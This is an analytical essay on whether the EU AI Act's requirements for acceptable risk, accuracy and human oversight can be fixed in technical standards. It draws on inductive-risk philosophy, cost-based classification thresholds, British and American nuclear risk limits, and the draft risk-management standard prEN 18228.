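# Whether acceptable risk, accuracy and human oversight can be specified technically for AI systems

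## What the claim says and the law it concerns

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs how organisations may sell and use AI systems in the EU. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems, those in uses or products where a failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as examples software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people for credit, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A system's provider is the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer is the organisation that uses it.

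Providers must make these systems safe enough, accurate enough and open enough to human control, but the Act gives almost no figures for what counts as enough. At the Commission's request, committees of experts are writing technical standards to supply the detail. Critics of this arrangement claim that no technical specification can settle the matter alone, because deciding how much is enough means weighing harms and benefits, often to different people, and engineers have no special authority to do that. The claim is plausible but easy to overstate, since regulators in other fields have published numerical limits on acceptable danger, and engineers work to them.

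### Three phrases in the Act

Article 9 concerns risk management. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, a provider must take measures until the residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures, is "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The article does not specify who judges this or on what scale. Providers must also reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Somebody must therefore set a number before testing, and the only condition is that it be appropriate to the system's intended purpose.

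SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, an annotated copy of part of the Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Engineers can often estimate the probability, but severity is harder to estimate when the harm is an unfair loan refusal rather than a broken arm. The Act covers both kinds of harm.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The legislators gave a figure for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes systems that recognise faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this rule for police, migration, border and asylum work if legislators consider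 it disproportionate.

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". In the copy of the text from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation (*Article 15*), one further paragraph requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, and another requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither paragraph sets a minimum level.

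Some of the criticism predates this wording. Michael Veale's *Value-Laden Areas for Standardisation in the AI Act* quotes the Commission's 2021 proposal, and legislators later changed all three articles. Article 9 would have required risks to be reduced "as far as possible" and now requires this as far as technically feasible. Article 14 gained the clause about commensurate oversight. Article 15 gained the paragraph on measurement and lost the words "in the light of their intended purpose", which survive almost unchanged in the preamble (Future of Life Institute, *Recital 74*). None of these changes sets a level of acceptable risk, accuracy or oversight, and the new clause in Article 14 needs one too, so criticism of the proposal on this point also applies to the law.

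### Goals in the law, detail in the standards

For many products, EU legislators set essential requirements, which are goals such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", without specifying the technical means of reaching them. At the European Commission's request, standards bodies then write European technical standards, called harmonised standards, that show how a product can meet these goals. In its request for AI standards, the Commission describes Articles 9 to 15 as essential requirements.

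CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's three recognised standards organisations, are working on the standards for AI. Pouget describes the process in *Standard Setting*. Experts from national standards bodies draft a text by consensus, interested parties comment on it, and consultants hired by the Commission check it against the request. If it passes, a reference to it appears in the EU's Official Journal.

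That last step creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a system that follows a standard cited in the Journal counts as complying with the law, but only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 40*). A provider may comply in another way, but it must then prove that it has done so. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the provider follows the standard, public authorities have the burden of disproving conformity. The Commission can also issue common specifications, which carry the same presumption under the European Commission's *Article 41*. What a standards committee writes about acceptable risk therefore has an effect close to that of legislation.

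The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later extended to August 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard to appear in July. It covers providers' quality management systems, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The others are still in development, including those on accuracy and human oversight and the draft risk standard prEN 18228.

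In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Articles 9, 14 and 15 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. The Act's general starting date had been 2 August 2026. The preamble to the amending act cites missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the delay. Committees that work by consensus can be late for many reasons, so the postponement is weak evidence that the articles' requirements are impossible to specify technically. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments leave the wording of the three articles unchanged but allow the Commission to limit how they apply to some products where sectoral law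 already gives equal protection.

### What a specification can fix

A specification may set a level, a method or a procedure. A level is how much is enough, for instance that a system must miss no more than 2% of the cases it is meant to find. A method is how to measure that miss rate, including which test data to use, how many cases to test, and how to allow for chance. A procedure sets out who chooses the level, on what grounds, and where they record the choice.

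The EU's rules already contain examples of levels, methods and procedures. The requirement that two people confirm a biometric match is a level. The benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage are methods. The duty to define thresholds before testing is a procedure. A quality management standard like EN 18286 is also mainly a procedure, since it concerns how a provider organises its work.

In its weak form, the critics' claim is that engineering facts alone do not determine what level of risk, accuracy or oversight is acceptable. Whoever sets the level makes a normative choice that depends partly on how they weigh harms, benefits or rights. The strong form is that no standard can usefully state such a level.

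One working standard with a sound number in it would refute the strong claim. The weak claim would still stand if somebody had weighed harms to arrive at the number, as legislators presumably did when they settled on two confirmations rather than one or three. To refute the weak claim, an opponent would need a level that follows from measurements alone. Measurements are sometimes enough to show that one system is better than another, since a system that makes fewer errors of every kind, for everybody, at no greater cost, is better however one weighs the errors. But such a comparison doesn't establish whether the better system is good enough.

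### Rudner's argument

The reasoning behind the weak claim is older than machine learning. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that ethical judgments are part of scientific method itself, not only of the choice of what to study. His argument has five steps.

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
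3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. How serious a mistake would be is an ethical question, so scientists make value judgments in their capacity as scientists.

Rudner's examples came from factory quality control. People want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The same reasoning applies to statistical significance, the conventional cut-off for treating a result as more than chance. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook of the time, according to which the three common cut-offs, 5%, 1% and 0.3%, had become established without any rigid theoretical justification.

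Philosophers now discuss this as the problem of inductive risk, a phrase that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk?*, traces to Carl Hempel. One objection is that scientists need not accept any hypothesis, because they can report that it has a probability of, say, 97% and let others decide what to do. Rudner anticipated this objection and answered that reporting a probability of 97% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 97%, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis.

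Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, disagreed, arguing that scientists should supply probabilities and leave the decision to the people who act on them. For example, tests might make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability could be high enough for a veterinarian to inoculate a monkey but too low for a physician to inoculate a child, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all must fail one of them. Jeffrey answered Rudner's rejoinder by saying that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. He admitted that his view had difficulties, perhaps fatal ones.

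The dispute matters less for standards than it might seem, because Jeffrey's reply concedes the weak claim. He moves the value judgment from the scientist to the physician and the veterinarian, who still have to make it. Product regulation also cannot stop at a probability, because somebody has to decide whether to accept a system for the market. Jeffrey gives a reason to doubt that a single level could suit every use of a system, which lends the strong claim some support. That support is limited, since he allowed that a scientist could make a separate decision for each use. A standard for one well-defined use might therefore state a level and avoid the problem of the child and the monkey.

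### The arithmetic of a threshold

Rudner's fourth step has an exact counterpart in machine learning. A classifier is a program that gives each case a probability of being positive, for example of being a fraudulent insurance claim. This example assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, so about one in ten of the claims it scores at 10% are fraudulent. It can err with a false positive, such as flagging a legitimate claim, or a false negative, such as missing a fraudulent one. C_FP and C_FN are the costs of these errors, and the example assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

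For a case with probability p, the expected cost of flagging it is (1 − p) × C_FP, since that is the chance of a false alarm times its cost. The expected cost of letting it pass is p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the score above which the system should flag a case. Computer scientists usually credit the formula to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). The threshold is 50% if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/21, or about 4.8%, if a miss is 20 times as bad. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) gives an example in which a miss is three times as bad and the threshold is 25%.

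The difference is large in practice. Suppose 1,000 cases all score 10%, and 100 of them are truly positive. Flagging every case produces 900 false alarms, and flagging none produces 100 misses. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the 100 misses are as bad as 2,000 false alarms, so the system should flag every case. If the two errors are equally bad, the same classifier with the same data should flag none.

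*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a recent paper on organ transplants, deals with this openly. It concerns a model that helps decide whether a deceased donor's kidney stays in the normal sequence of offers or leaves it. A false positive keeps in sequence a kidney that should have left, and a false negative removes one that should have stayed. The researchers fixed seven values in advance for the relative weight of the two errors, rather than deriving it from their data. The values run from a tenth to nine, which correspond to thresholds from about 91% down to 10%. The results they describe in detail use a half, which gives a threshold of two thirds. Their approach is close to Jeffrey's recommendation to publish the analysis for a range of values and let the people responsible pick one.

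Better data can inform the choice of ratio but cannot determine it. Researchers can measure some costs, such as the price of an extra investigation or the average loss from an undetected fraud. They could also survey the public, or work backwards from the thresholds that human experts already apply. A sensible committee would want these findings, but someone still has to decide that the ratio ought to follow them. The two errors also tend to harm different people, the insurer when a fraud is missed and an honest claimant when there is a false alarm, and measuring either loss does not show how much weight to give one against the other.

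The formula gives a decision threshold, whereas Article 15 calls for something closer to an acceptance threshold, the measured performance a system must reach before anyone may use it. Setting an acceptance threshold also involves the cost ratio. Suppose that in 1,000 cases system A raises 30 false alarms and misses 5 positives, while system B raises 10 false alarms and misses 10 positives. B is more accurate, at 98% against 96.5%, but A is better if a miss counts for more than four false alarms. A standard that uses accuracy as its measure implicitly sets the ratio at one to one. After ranking the two systems, its drafters would still need to set the minimum performance required.

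### Veale's list

Veale, an academic at University College London, went through the proposed Act article by article and listed the choices of this kind that a standards body would face. He found many more than the three phrases suggest.

The drafters must decide which risks count in risk management. The proposal referred to rights ranging from human dignity to fair trial and environmental protection, but did not specify whether the risks to consider were to individuals or to groups. Drafters would have to decide whether to include representational harms, such as a search engine reproducing stereotypes, alongside harms like a lost job or loan. They would also have to decide whether a provider must talk to the people affected.

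Veale's criticism of the data requirements focused on the duty to examine "relevant assumptions". Data on past crimes covers only the crimes that were observed, and treating grades as achievement relies on an assumption that is sometimes false. This raises the questions of how wrong such an assumption must be to become unacceptable, and to whom. Measures of bias also involve choices, but Veale warned against treating them as the core of the problem when they are only its most visible part. Record-keeping creates a conflict too, because logs detailed enough to reveal threats to people's rights may require collecting a lot of data.

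On accuracy, Veale asked which performance measures a standard would permit, whether they would penalise systems that do badly for particular groups, and whether laboratory tests would be enough or providers would need trials in real conditions. He also asked whether any declared performance would be too low to be lawful. The adopted Article 15 sets no numerical minimum.

Most of these are questions of method and procedure. If Veale is right about them, the weak claim stated above is too modest, because values also affect what to measure and whom to ask. Veale seems to be right, as the example of systems A and B suggests. A standard can still address method. Once people have decided which errors matter and for whom, some ways of counting them are better than others, and engineers are the right people to judge which are better.

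A system should warn its overseer when its confidence in an output is low. In the note, Veale asked whether 80% confidence should be enough to trigger a red warning. He argued that standards bodies make a heavily value-laden decision if they set the figure, and are not really offering a standard if they leave it to providers. The cost formula supports his first point. At 80% confidence the chance of error is 20%, so setting the threshold there is right only if an unnoticed error is four times as bad as a needless warning. An engineer can calculate that ratio, but whether it is correct for a judge, a recruiter or a border guard is a value judgment.

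The second half is less secure, since a standard of some kind could still require providers to choose a figure by a set procedure, give reasons for it, and publish it before testing. Veale's answer is that even leaving the choice to providers is value-laden, because a provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, which the authorities then have to disprove. A provider could choose a lax figure, document it impeccably and still gain the presumption. A regulator could reply that, given the limit in Article 40, a standard that sets no level does not cover the requirement of an appropriate level, and so creates no presumption about it. That reading is plausible, but it would deprive providers of much of the legal certainty that the standards are meant to give them.

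Veale also saw a trade-off in how specific standards should be. He thought a single standard for all high-risk systems would have to be so general that it might as well copy out the Act, and he found it ridiculous to hold a system that helps judges and one that monitors a telecoms network to the same text. More specific standards would be more useful but would contain more value judgments, made by bodies he considered very unrepresentative of anyone outside the technical world. This objection concerns who decides, which standards bodies and regulators have since made proposals about. It does not rule out good numbers, provided that someone with the authority to weigh the harms has chosen them.

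## Nuclear and industrial safety: numerical limits on the risk of death

Nuclear regulators have published figures for acceptable risk since the 1980s, which counts against the strong claim that no standard can usefully state such figures. The best known appear in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, which at that time also licensed nuclear sites.

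A worker's yearly risk of death should not exceed about 1 in 1,000, and a member of the public's yearly risk of death from any large industrial plant should not exceed 1 in 10,000. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and would not normally demand improvements that cost money. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

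HSE calls risks in this middle band tolerable rather than acceptable. People tolerate a risk to gain some benefit, on the understanding that someone will keep it under review and reduce it where possible. The EU's AI Act requires only that residual risk be "acceptable", so it needs one threshold rather than the British scheme's two.

### Where the British numbers came from

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. The energy secretary promised public discussion of safety when he approved the station, and HSE published its document on 4 February 1988 (Hansard, 1988). HSE's director general chaired the working group that prepared it, which included officials such as the chief nuclear inspector and outsiders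 such as an experimental psychologist and a professor of software reliability.

The group based the worker limit on the risks British workers already faced. A risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year was the most that any large category of workers, such as coal-face miners or roofworkers, ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small categories, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE thought 1 in 1,000 was a reasonable limit. The figure came from accident statistics, which HSE admitted had gaps. Using the risk of the most dangerous ordinary jobs as the limit for every job was a choice, and the group could have used the average for heavy industry instead.

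The limit for the public was based on less evidence. HSE thought it clearly had to be at least ten times lower than the limit for workers, and noted that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. No measurement could have shown that a round number like ten was right and that five or fifty was wrong.

Michael Barnes QC, who held the next large inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, because it was "broadly achievable and measurable". In this case engineers did influence the level, by showing what was achievable in a new station. Barnes also proposed an average limit of 1 in 5,000 for workers on a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard because an operator could lower the average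 by including staff who never go near radiation.

A yearly risk of death of 1 in a million is roughly a person's risk of electrocution at home and about a hundredth of the risk from traffic. HSE judged that people do not change their ordinary behaviour over a risk this small, provided they get some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions.

The engineers mainly estimated how dangerous a given plant is. They collect failure rates for components, calculate how much radioactivity each kind of failure would release, work out what dose a hypothetical person nearby would receive in different weather, and add up the chances. In 1988 this method put the chance of an uncontrolled release from a reactor at about 1 in a million a year. HSE then allowed for human error and other things the engineers could not quantify, and estimated that the true figure was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000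 a year.

The limit for accidents that kill many people at once came from a political decision. HSE studied the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) bases a general criterion on that decision: the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency at a single major site is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE warned that the criterion might not suit other dangers, such as burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

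### The American goals

The United States set different numbers through a similar process. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, an expert committee urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set numerical safety goals, and in 1980 it sent the commissioners a trial version. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes setting the criteria as a "predominantly social and political task" and estimating risk as the technical part. The trial version supports that description, because it would have had operators spend up to $5 million to prevent an early death but only $1 million to prevent a later death from cancer, and it gave extra weight to accidents with many early deaths.

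Other proposals included one from the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, to limit the most exposed individual's risk of death to 1 in 100,000 a year. The NRC held two workshops in 1981 with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft in 1982, and tried out a revised version for two years from 1983.

The final policy of 1986 has two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The earlier drafts used 50 miles for cancer. The smaller radius makes the objective stricter because the average no longer includes distant people with little exposure. The radius, like the percentage, therefore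 helps set the level of acceptable risk.

The commissioners explained that 0.1% was low enough for a plant's neighbours to have no special concern about it, though a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. HSE put the average yearly chance of contracting a fatal cancer at 1 in 300, and 0.1% of that is 1 in 300,000, which is thirty times stricter than Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000. The two are not quite comparable, since the American figure is a goal for the average neighbour and the British one is a ceiling for anybody. But both regulators were working with much the same physics, which left them room to choose different numbers.

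Neither set of figures is a rigid legal rule. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001) told the commissioners that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation", although it had influenced regulatory decisions. HSE likewise says its limits are guidelines to interpret with common sense.

### An ALARP calculation

The legal test behind ALARP comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case quoted in HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may decline a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A rule to reduce risk "as far as possible" might not let the owner take the burden into account.

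HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. Eliminating the risk would save, on average,

20 × 0.00001 × 25 = 0.005 lives.

At £1,336,800 a life, in 2003 prices, this is worth £6,684. Including the injuries avoided, the total benefit is £9,283. HSE then multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which in this case is unlikely to exceed 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

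Suppose a device that eliminates the risk costs £60,000 (a price added here for illustration), which is about 6.5 times the benefit. The company must install it if the disproportion factor is 10, but need not if the factor is 3.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties in an explosion | 20 deaths, 340 injuries | Engineers' estimate |
| Frequency of an explosion | 1 in 100,000 a year | Engineers' estimate |
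| Life of the plant | 25 years | Company's estimate |
| Cost of the device | £60,000 | Measurement (market price) |
| Value of preventing a death | £1,336,800 | Officials' choice, informed by research |
| Disproportion factor | 10 | Regulator's choice |

The value placed on a life is partly measured and partly chosen. Economists infer it from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid small risks, and the results vary widely. In the late 1980s the Department of Transport proposed £500,000 for its road schemes. According to HSE, this was at the very bottom of the range because the department did not want to move too far from earlier values that the government and the public had accepted. HSE based its own valuations on the transport figure, and its checklist doubles the value for deaths from cancer.

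No comparable research supports the disproportion factor. HSE's nuclear inspectors start from figures the agency gave to the Sizewell B inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE has no formula for deciding when disproportion becomes gross and judges each case separately. Nail (2025) reports that the UK's highest court criticised the gross disproportion test itself in 2011, saying that its use put "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute.

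Uncertainty about the facts can matter just as much. HSE warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If the explosion were three times as likely, the benefit would be about £27,900, and the company would have to install the £60,000 device even with a disproportion factor of 3. Data showing this higher likelihood would settle the case for two people who disagreed about whether the factor should be 3 or 10, even though measurement cannot determine which factor is right.

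### Starr and Fischhoff on what people accept

HSE's worker limit relies on an inference that scholars had already disputed. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of its technologies, so analysts could infer acceptable levels of risk from accident statistics. He concluded that people accept much greater risks from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. According to NRC's history, he applied similar reasoning to reactors in 1981, suggesting an upper bound on the risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, because people normally accept that much risk in daily life.

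Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues (1981) replied in *Acceptable Risk* that people accept options, which come with benefits, costs and alternatives, and never a risk on its own. The most acceptable option need not be the one with the least risk. On this view, a roofer who faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year has accepted a job and a wage, perhaps in a town with little other work. The same roofer might refuse that risk for less money, or stop accepting it after learning that a cheap harness could halve it.

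HSE's own practice supports Fischhoff's view that the tolerable level of risk depends on the alternatives. The agency is stricter about proposed housing near a chemical plant than about houses already there, because refusing planning permission costs less than making an existing site safer. The benchmark for new reactors is ten times stricter than the general limit because designers can meet it.

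Fischhoff's argument is a stronger objection to how HSE derived its limit than to how HSE uses it. The limit is a ceiling, and below it ALARP requires the operator to compare actual options and their costs, much as Fischhoff would want. A ceiling can be useful even if nobody can prove that it is set at exactly the right level. But the argument does rule out treating 1 in 1,000 as a finding about human preferences that regulators could apply to another technology.

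### What a published limit is good for

Numerical limits can make safety standards more consistent. Layfield found that the nuclear inspectors' safety principles differed from the state electricity company's design criteria, and he asked both to remove avoidable inconsistencies, as HSE later recorded. A common scale also lets officials compare the risks of a reactor with those of a refinery. Finally, a ceiling on risk protects the few people who live next to a plant. Under cost-benefit analysis alone, a large enough benefit to the country could justify exposing them to almost any danger.

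A second advantage of a numerical limit is accountability, because objectors can challenge a figure more easily than the word "acceptable". Barnes could examine HSE's figure in public, argue that it was too lax for a new reactor, and get a stricter benchmark.

The argument from legal certainty is weaker. The limits are precise, but HSE concedes that they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 12,984 in agriculture, forestry and related work and 1 in 21,438 in construction, both far below the worker limit. Most decisions therefore depend on the vague requirement to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Many people in the industry told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which the UK government set up to review nuclear regulation, that uncertainty over "reasonably practicable" encouraged excessive caution (interim report, 2025).

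A limit that rarely affects a decision may not refute the strong claim. The benchmark for new reactors is a better example because it is close to the risks that some people would face. HSE estimated that a handful of people near a new station could face a risk slightly above it.

Who should set the level of tolerable risk is still unsettled. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) concluded that the government, not individual regulators, must define the national standard. It also listed "defining acceptable levels of risk" among the tasks of a proposed new commission. Ministers promised an independent expert panel on how to interpret the tolerability framework, according to UK Parliament's *Government Response to the Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026). 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026) considers how the wider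 reforms might weaken regulatory independence.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI and rights

The limits concern death, which officials can count and almost everybody wants to avoid, but HSE still had to simplify. A fatal cancer from radiation typically shortens life by about 15 years and a fatal accident by about 35, yet HSE counts each as one death in its limits. HSE also found no agreed way to weigh a child's death against an elderly person's in mass accidents. It offers no comparable limits for injury or illness.

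Discrimination is harder to reduce to one count than deaths are. Suppose a lender scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 80 in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A system that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors for either group, but it would approve 80 applicants from the first and 60 from the second. To approve 70 from each, the lender would have to refuse ten people in the first group who would have repaid and accept ten in the second who will default. An engineer can measure the gap in approvals and the gap in errors exactly, but limiting one is a different rule from limiting the other, and somebody has to decide which gap the law is meant to prevent.

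AI systems in some ways provide better data than reactors. Meltdowns are rare, whereas a hiring or credit system makes thousands of decisions, so a provider that knows which group each applicant belongs to can quickly compare approval rates across groups. Errors are harder to count, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. Self-driving cars raise the separate problem of proving a very low accident rate.

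HSE and the NRC could also compare their limits with a background level of risk. People live with the risks of traffic accidents and household electricity, so a small addition to them can seem reasonable. Discrimination has a background level too, but the law is meant to eliminate it. A standard that let a hiring system add 0.1% to existing discrimination would treat that discrimination as normal.

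Numerical limits can be based on rights. HSE describes its ceilings as equity-based, meaning that they start from everyone's unconditional right to a certain level of protection. But HSE does not rely on averages alone. In the late 1990s, the public's average risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, below the broadly acceptable level, yet HSE still took firm enforcement action against landlords, often letting to young people, who had skipped cheap safety checks. A discrimination standard would also need to consider who bears the harm and why, which an average does not show.

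The last condition for a numerical limit is an authority entitled to choose it. HSE answered to a commission whose members represented employers, employees, local authorities and the public, and ministers and two public inquiries backed its figures. It still wrote that weighing the benefits of nuclear power against the risks was a matter for Parliament and the public. The EU's legislators have at least as strong a mandate for AI, and they used it when they required two people to confirm a biometric match. They set no figure for acceptable risk or accuracy, and left the detail to committees that Veale considers unrepresentative. For AI that can physically injure people, such as software in a surgical robot, deaths and injuries can be counted, and hospitals have data on operations done without it. A limit like the British one would be feasible for such systems if the legislators, or a body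 they had authorised to weigh the harms, were willing to choose it.

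## The EU's draft standard for AI risk management

The committee writing Europe's AI standards has so far declined to set a limit like the British one. Its draft on risk management, prEN 18228, is meant to help providers comply with Article 9 of the AI Act, which requires residual risk to be judged acceptable. Under the scope clause in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), providers must establish objective criteria for risk acceptability, but the standard "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Each provider follows the standard's procedure and sets the level itself.

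That clause is recent. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) described a draft with methods for determining whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". A revised scope was then awaiting approval, and the scope of the May 2026 version no longer mentions such methods. The rest of the text may have changed less, since it still has clauses on evaluating the remaining risk. But the new wording makes clear who decides what level of risk is acceptable.

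### Where the draft stands

The working group finished its text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, opened on 7 May 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's catalogue (ISS's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Germany's institute took comments later, from 11 September to 11 November (DIN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have published the standard yet. iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the forecast publication date, eight months before Article 9 begins to apply to hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in Annex III.

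If the enquiry is positive, the draft may go straight to publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary measure that lets AI standards skip the usual formal vote. The committee would then address enquiry comments in the next version, so a national body's sound objection to the scope clause could leave the first edition unchanged.

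prEN 18228 could fail its enquiry and still reach the Official Journal before December 2027 if it moves as quickly as EN 18286, the standard on quality management. EN 18286 failed its enquiry in January 2026, both on the number of national members in favour and on the population-weighted count, and drew 1,288 comments. The committee revised it, and the formal vote closed on 11 June, as iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records. In October it became the first harmonised standard under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Until prEN 18228 is also published in the Official Journal, a provider can gain a presumption of conformity for the way it organises its work, but not for its judgment that a system's remaining risk is acceptable.

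### The steps a provider follows

Suppose a company develops a tool that scores job applicants. The draft would take it through roughly these steps.

1. Management adopts a policy for setting risk acceptability criteria. The company then sets criteria for each residual risk and for the overall residual risk.
2. The company looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, in the tool's intended use and in any misuse it can reasonably foresee. Training data from years when employers hired few women would be a hazard. A recruiter who rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their applications would be a foreseeable misuse.
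3. It estimates each risk, combining the probability of harm with its severity.
4. It compares each estimate with its criteria.
5. It reduces the risks, for instance by retraining the model, and verifies that the measures work.
6. It judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.
7. Once the tool is on the market, it collects information from use, reviews it and acts on what it finds.

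The draft also has a clause on testing, including tests in real conditions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, the analysis must cover how autonomous the system is, so a provider has to work out which actions need a person's involvement.

Engineers can do much of this well, such as finding out how often the tool rejects qualified women and whether retraining helps. But they can't complete the comparisons in steps 4 and 6 until somebody has set the criteria. The clause on criteria takes up about four of the draft's 71 pages.

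The word "objective" is of limited help in setting the criteria. The draft defines objective evidence as data supporting the existence or truth of something, and an informative annex discusses such evidence in relation to the criteria. A criterion is objective in a useful sense if two people who apply it to the same test results reach the same verdict. "Reject no more than 40% of qualified applicants" meets that condition, but so would a limit of 20% or 60%, and no test result would show which of the three to adopt.

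In iTeh Standards' sample, the draft defines acceptable risk as the level accepted "in a given context based on the current values of society". It treats "tolerable risk" as a synonym, although HSE distinguishes the two. The definition gives providers some direction, since they may not rely only on their own appetite for risk and have to form a view of what society accepts. HSE had a public inquiry to draw on when forming such a view.

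A company that sells recruitment software has far weaker means. The draft defines consultation as seeking views before making a decision, and a note describes it as useful for considering different views when setting criteria. Charities, advocacy groups and independent experts can stand in for the people affected. Consultation may well reveal harms that the engineers missed. It may also show that applicants and employers want different things, and the provider, which the employers pay, then has to choose between them.

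The provider also cannot take a figure from another source. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), neither the impact assessment behind the Act nor the Commission's later guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) states that no major framework for governing AI, in the EU or elsewhere, has specified what acceptable risk means in measurable terms or how to verify compliance with such a threshold.

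### Harm to a right

Earlier international standards on risk mostly concerned risks to organisations. ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, usually those of the organisation using the standard. The Commission's in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, argued in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that standards for the Act had to address risks to individuals instead, and had to contain requirements clear enough to apply. The draft follows the first part of that advice by covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excluding risks faced by organisations.

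The drafters changed the definition of harm to bring rights into a process built for product safety. Harm now includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no detriment. The draft gives the example of accessing someone's private information without consent, which interferes with the right to privacy even if nothing bad follows.

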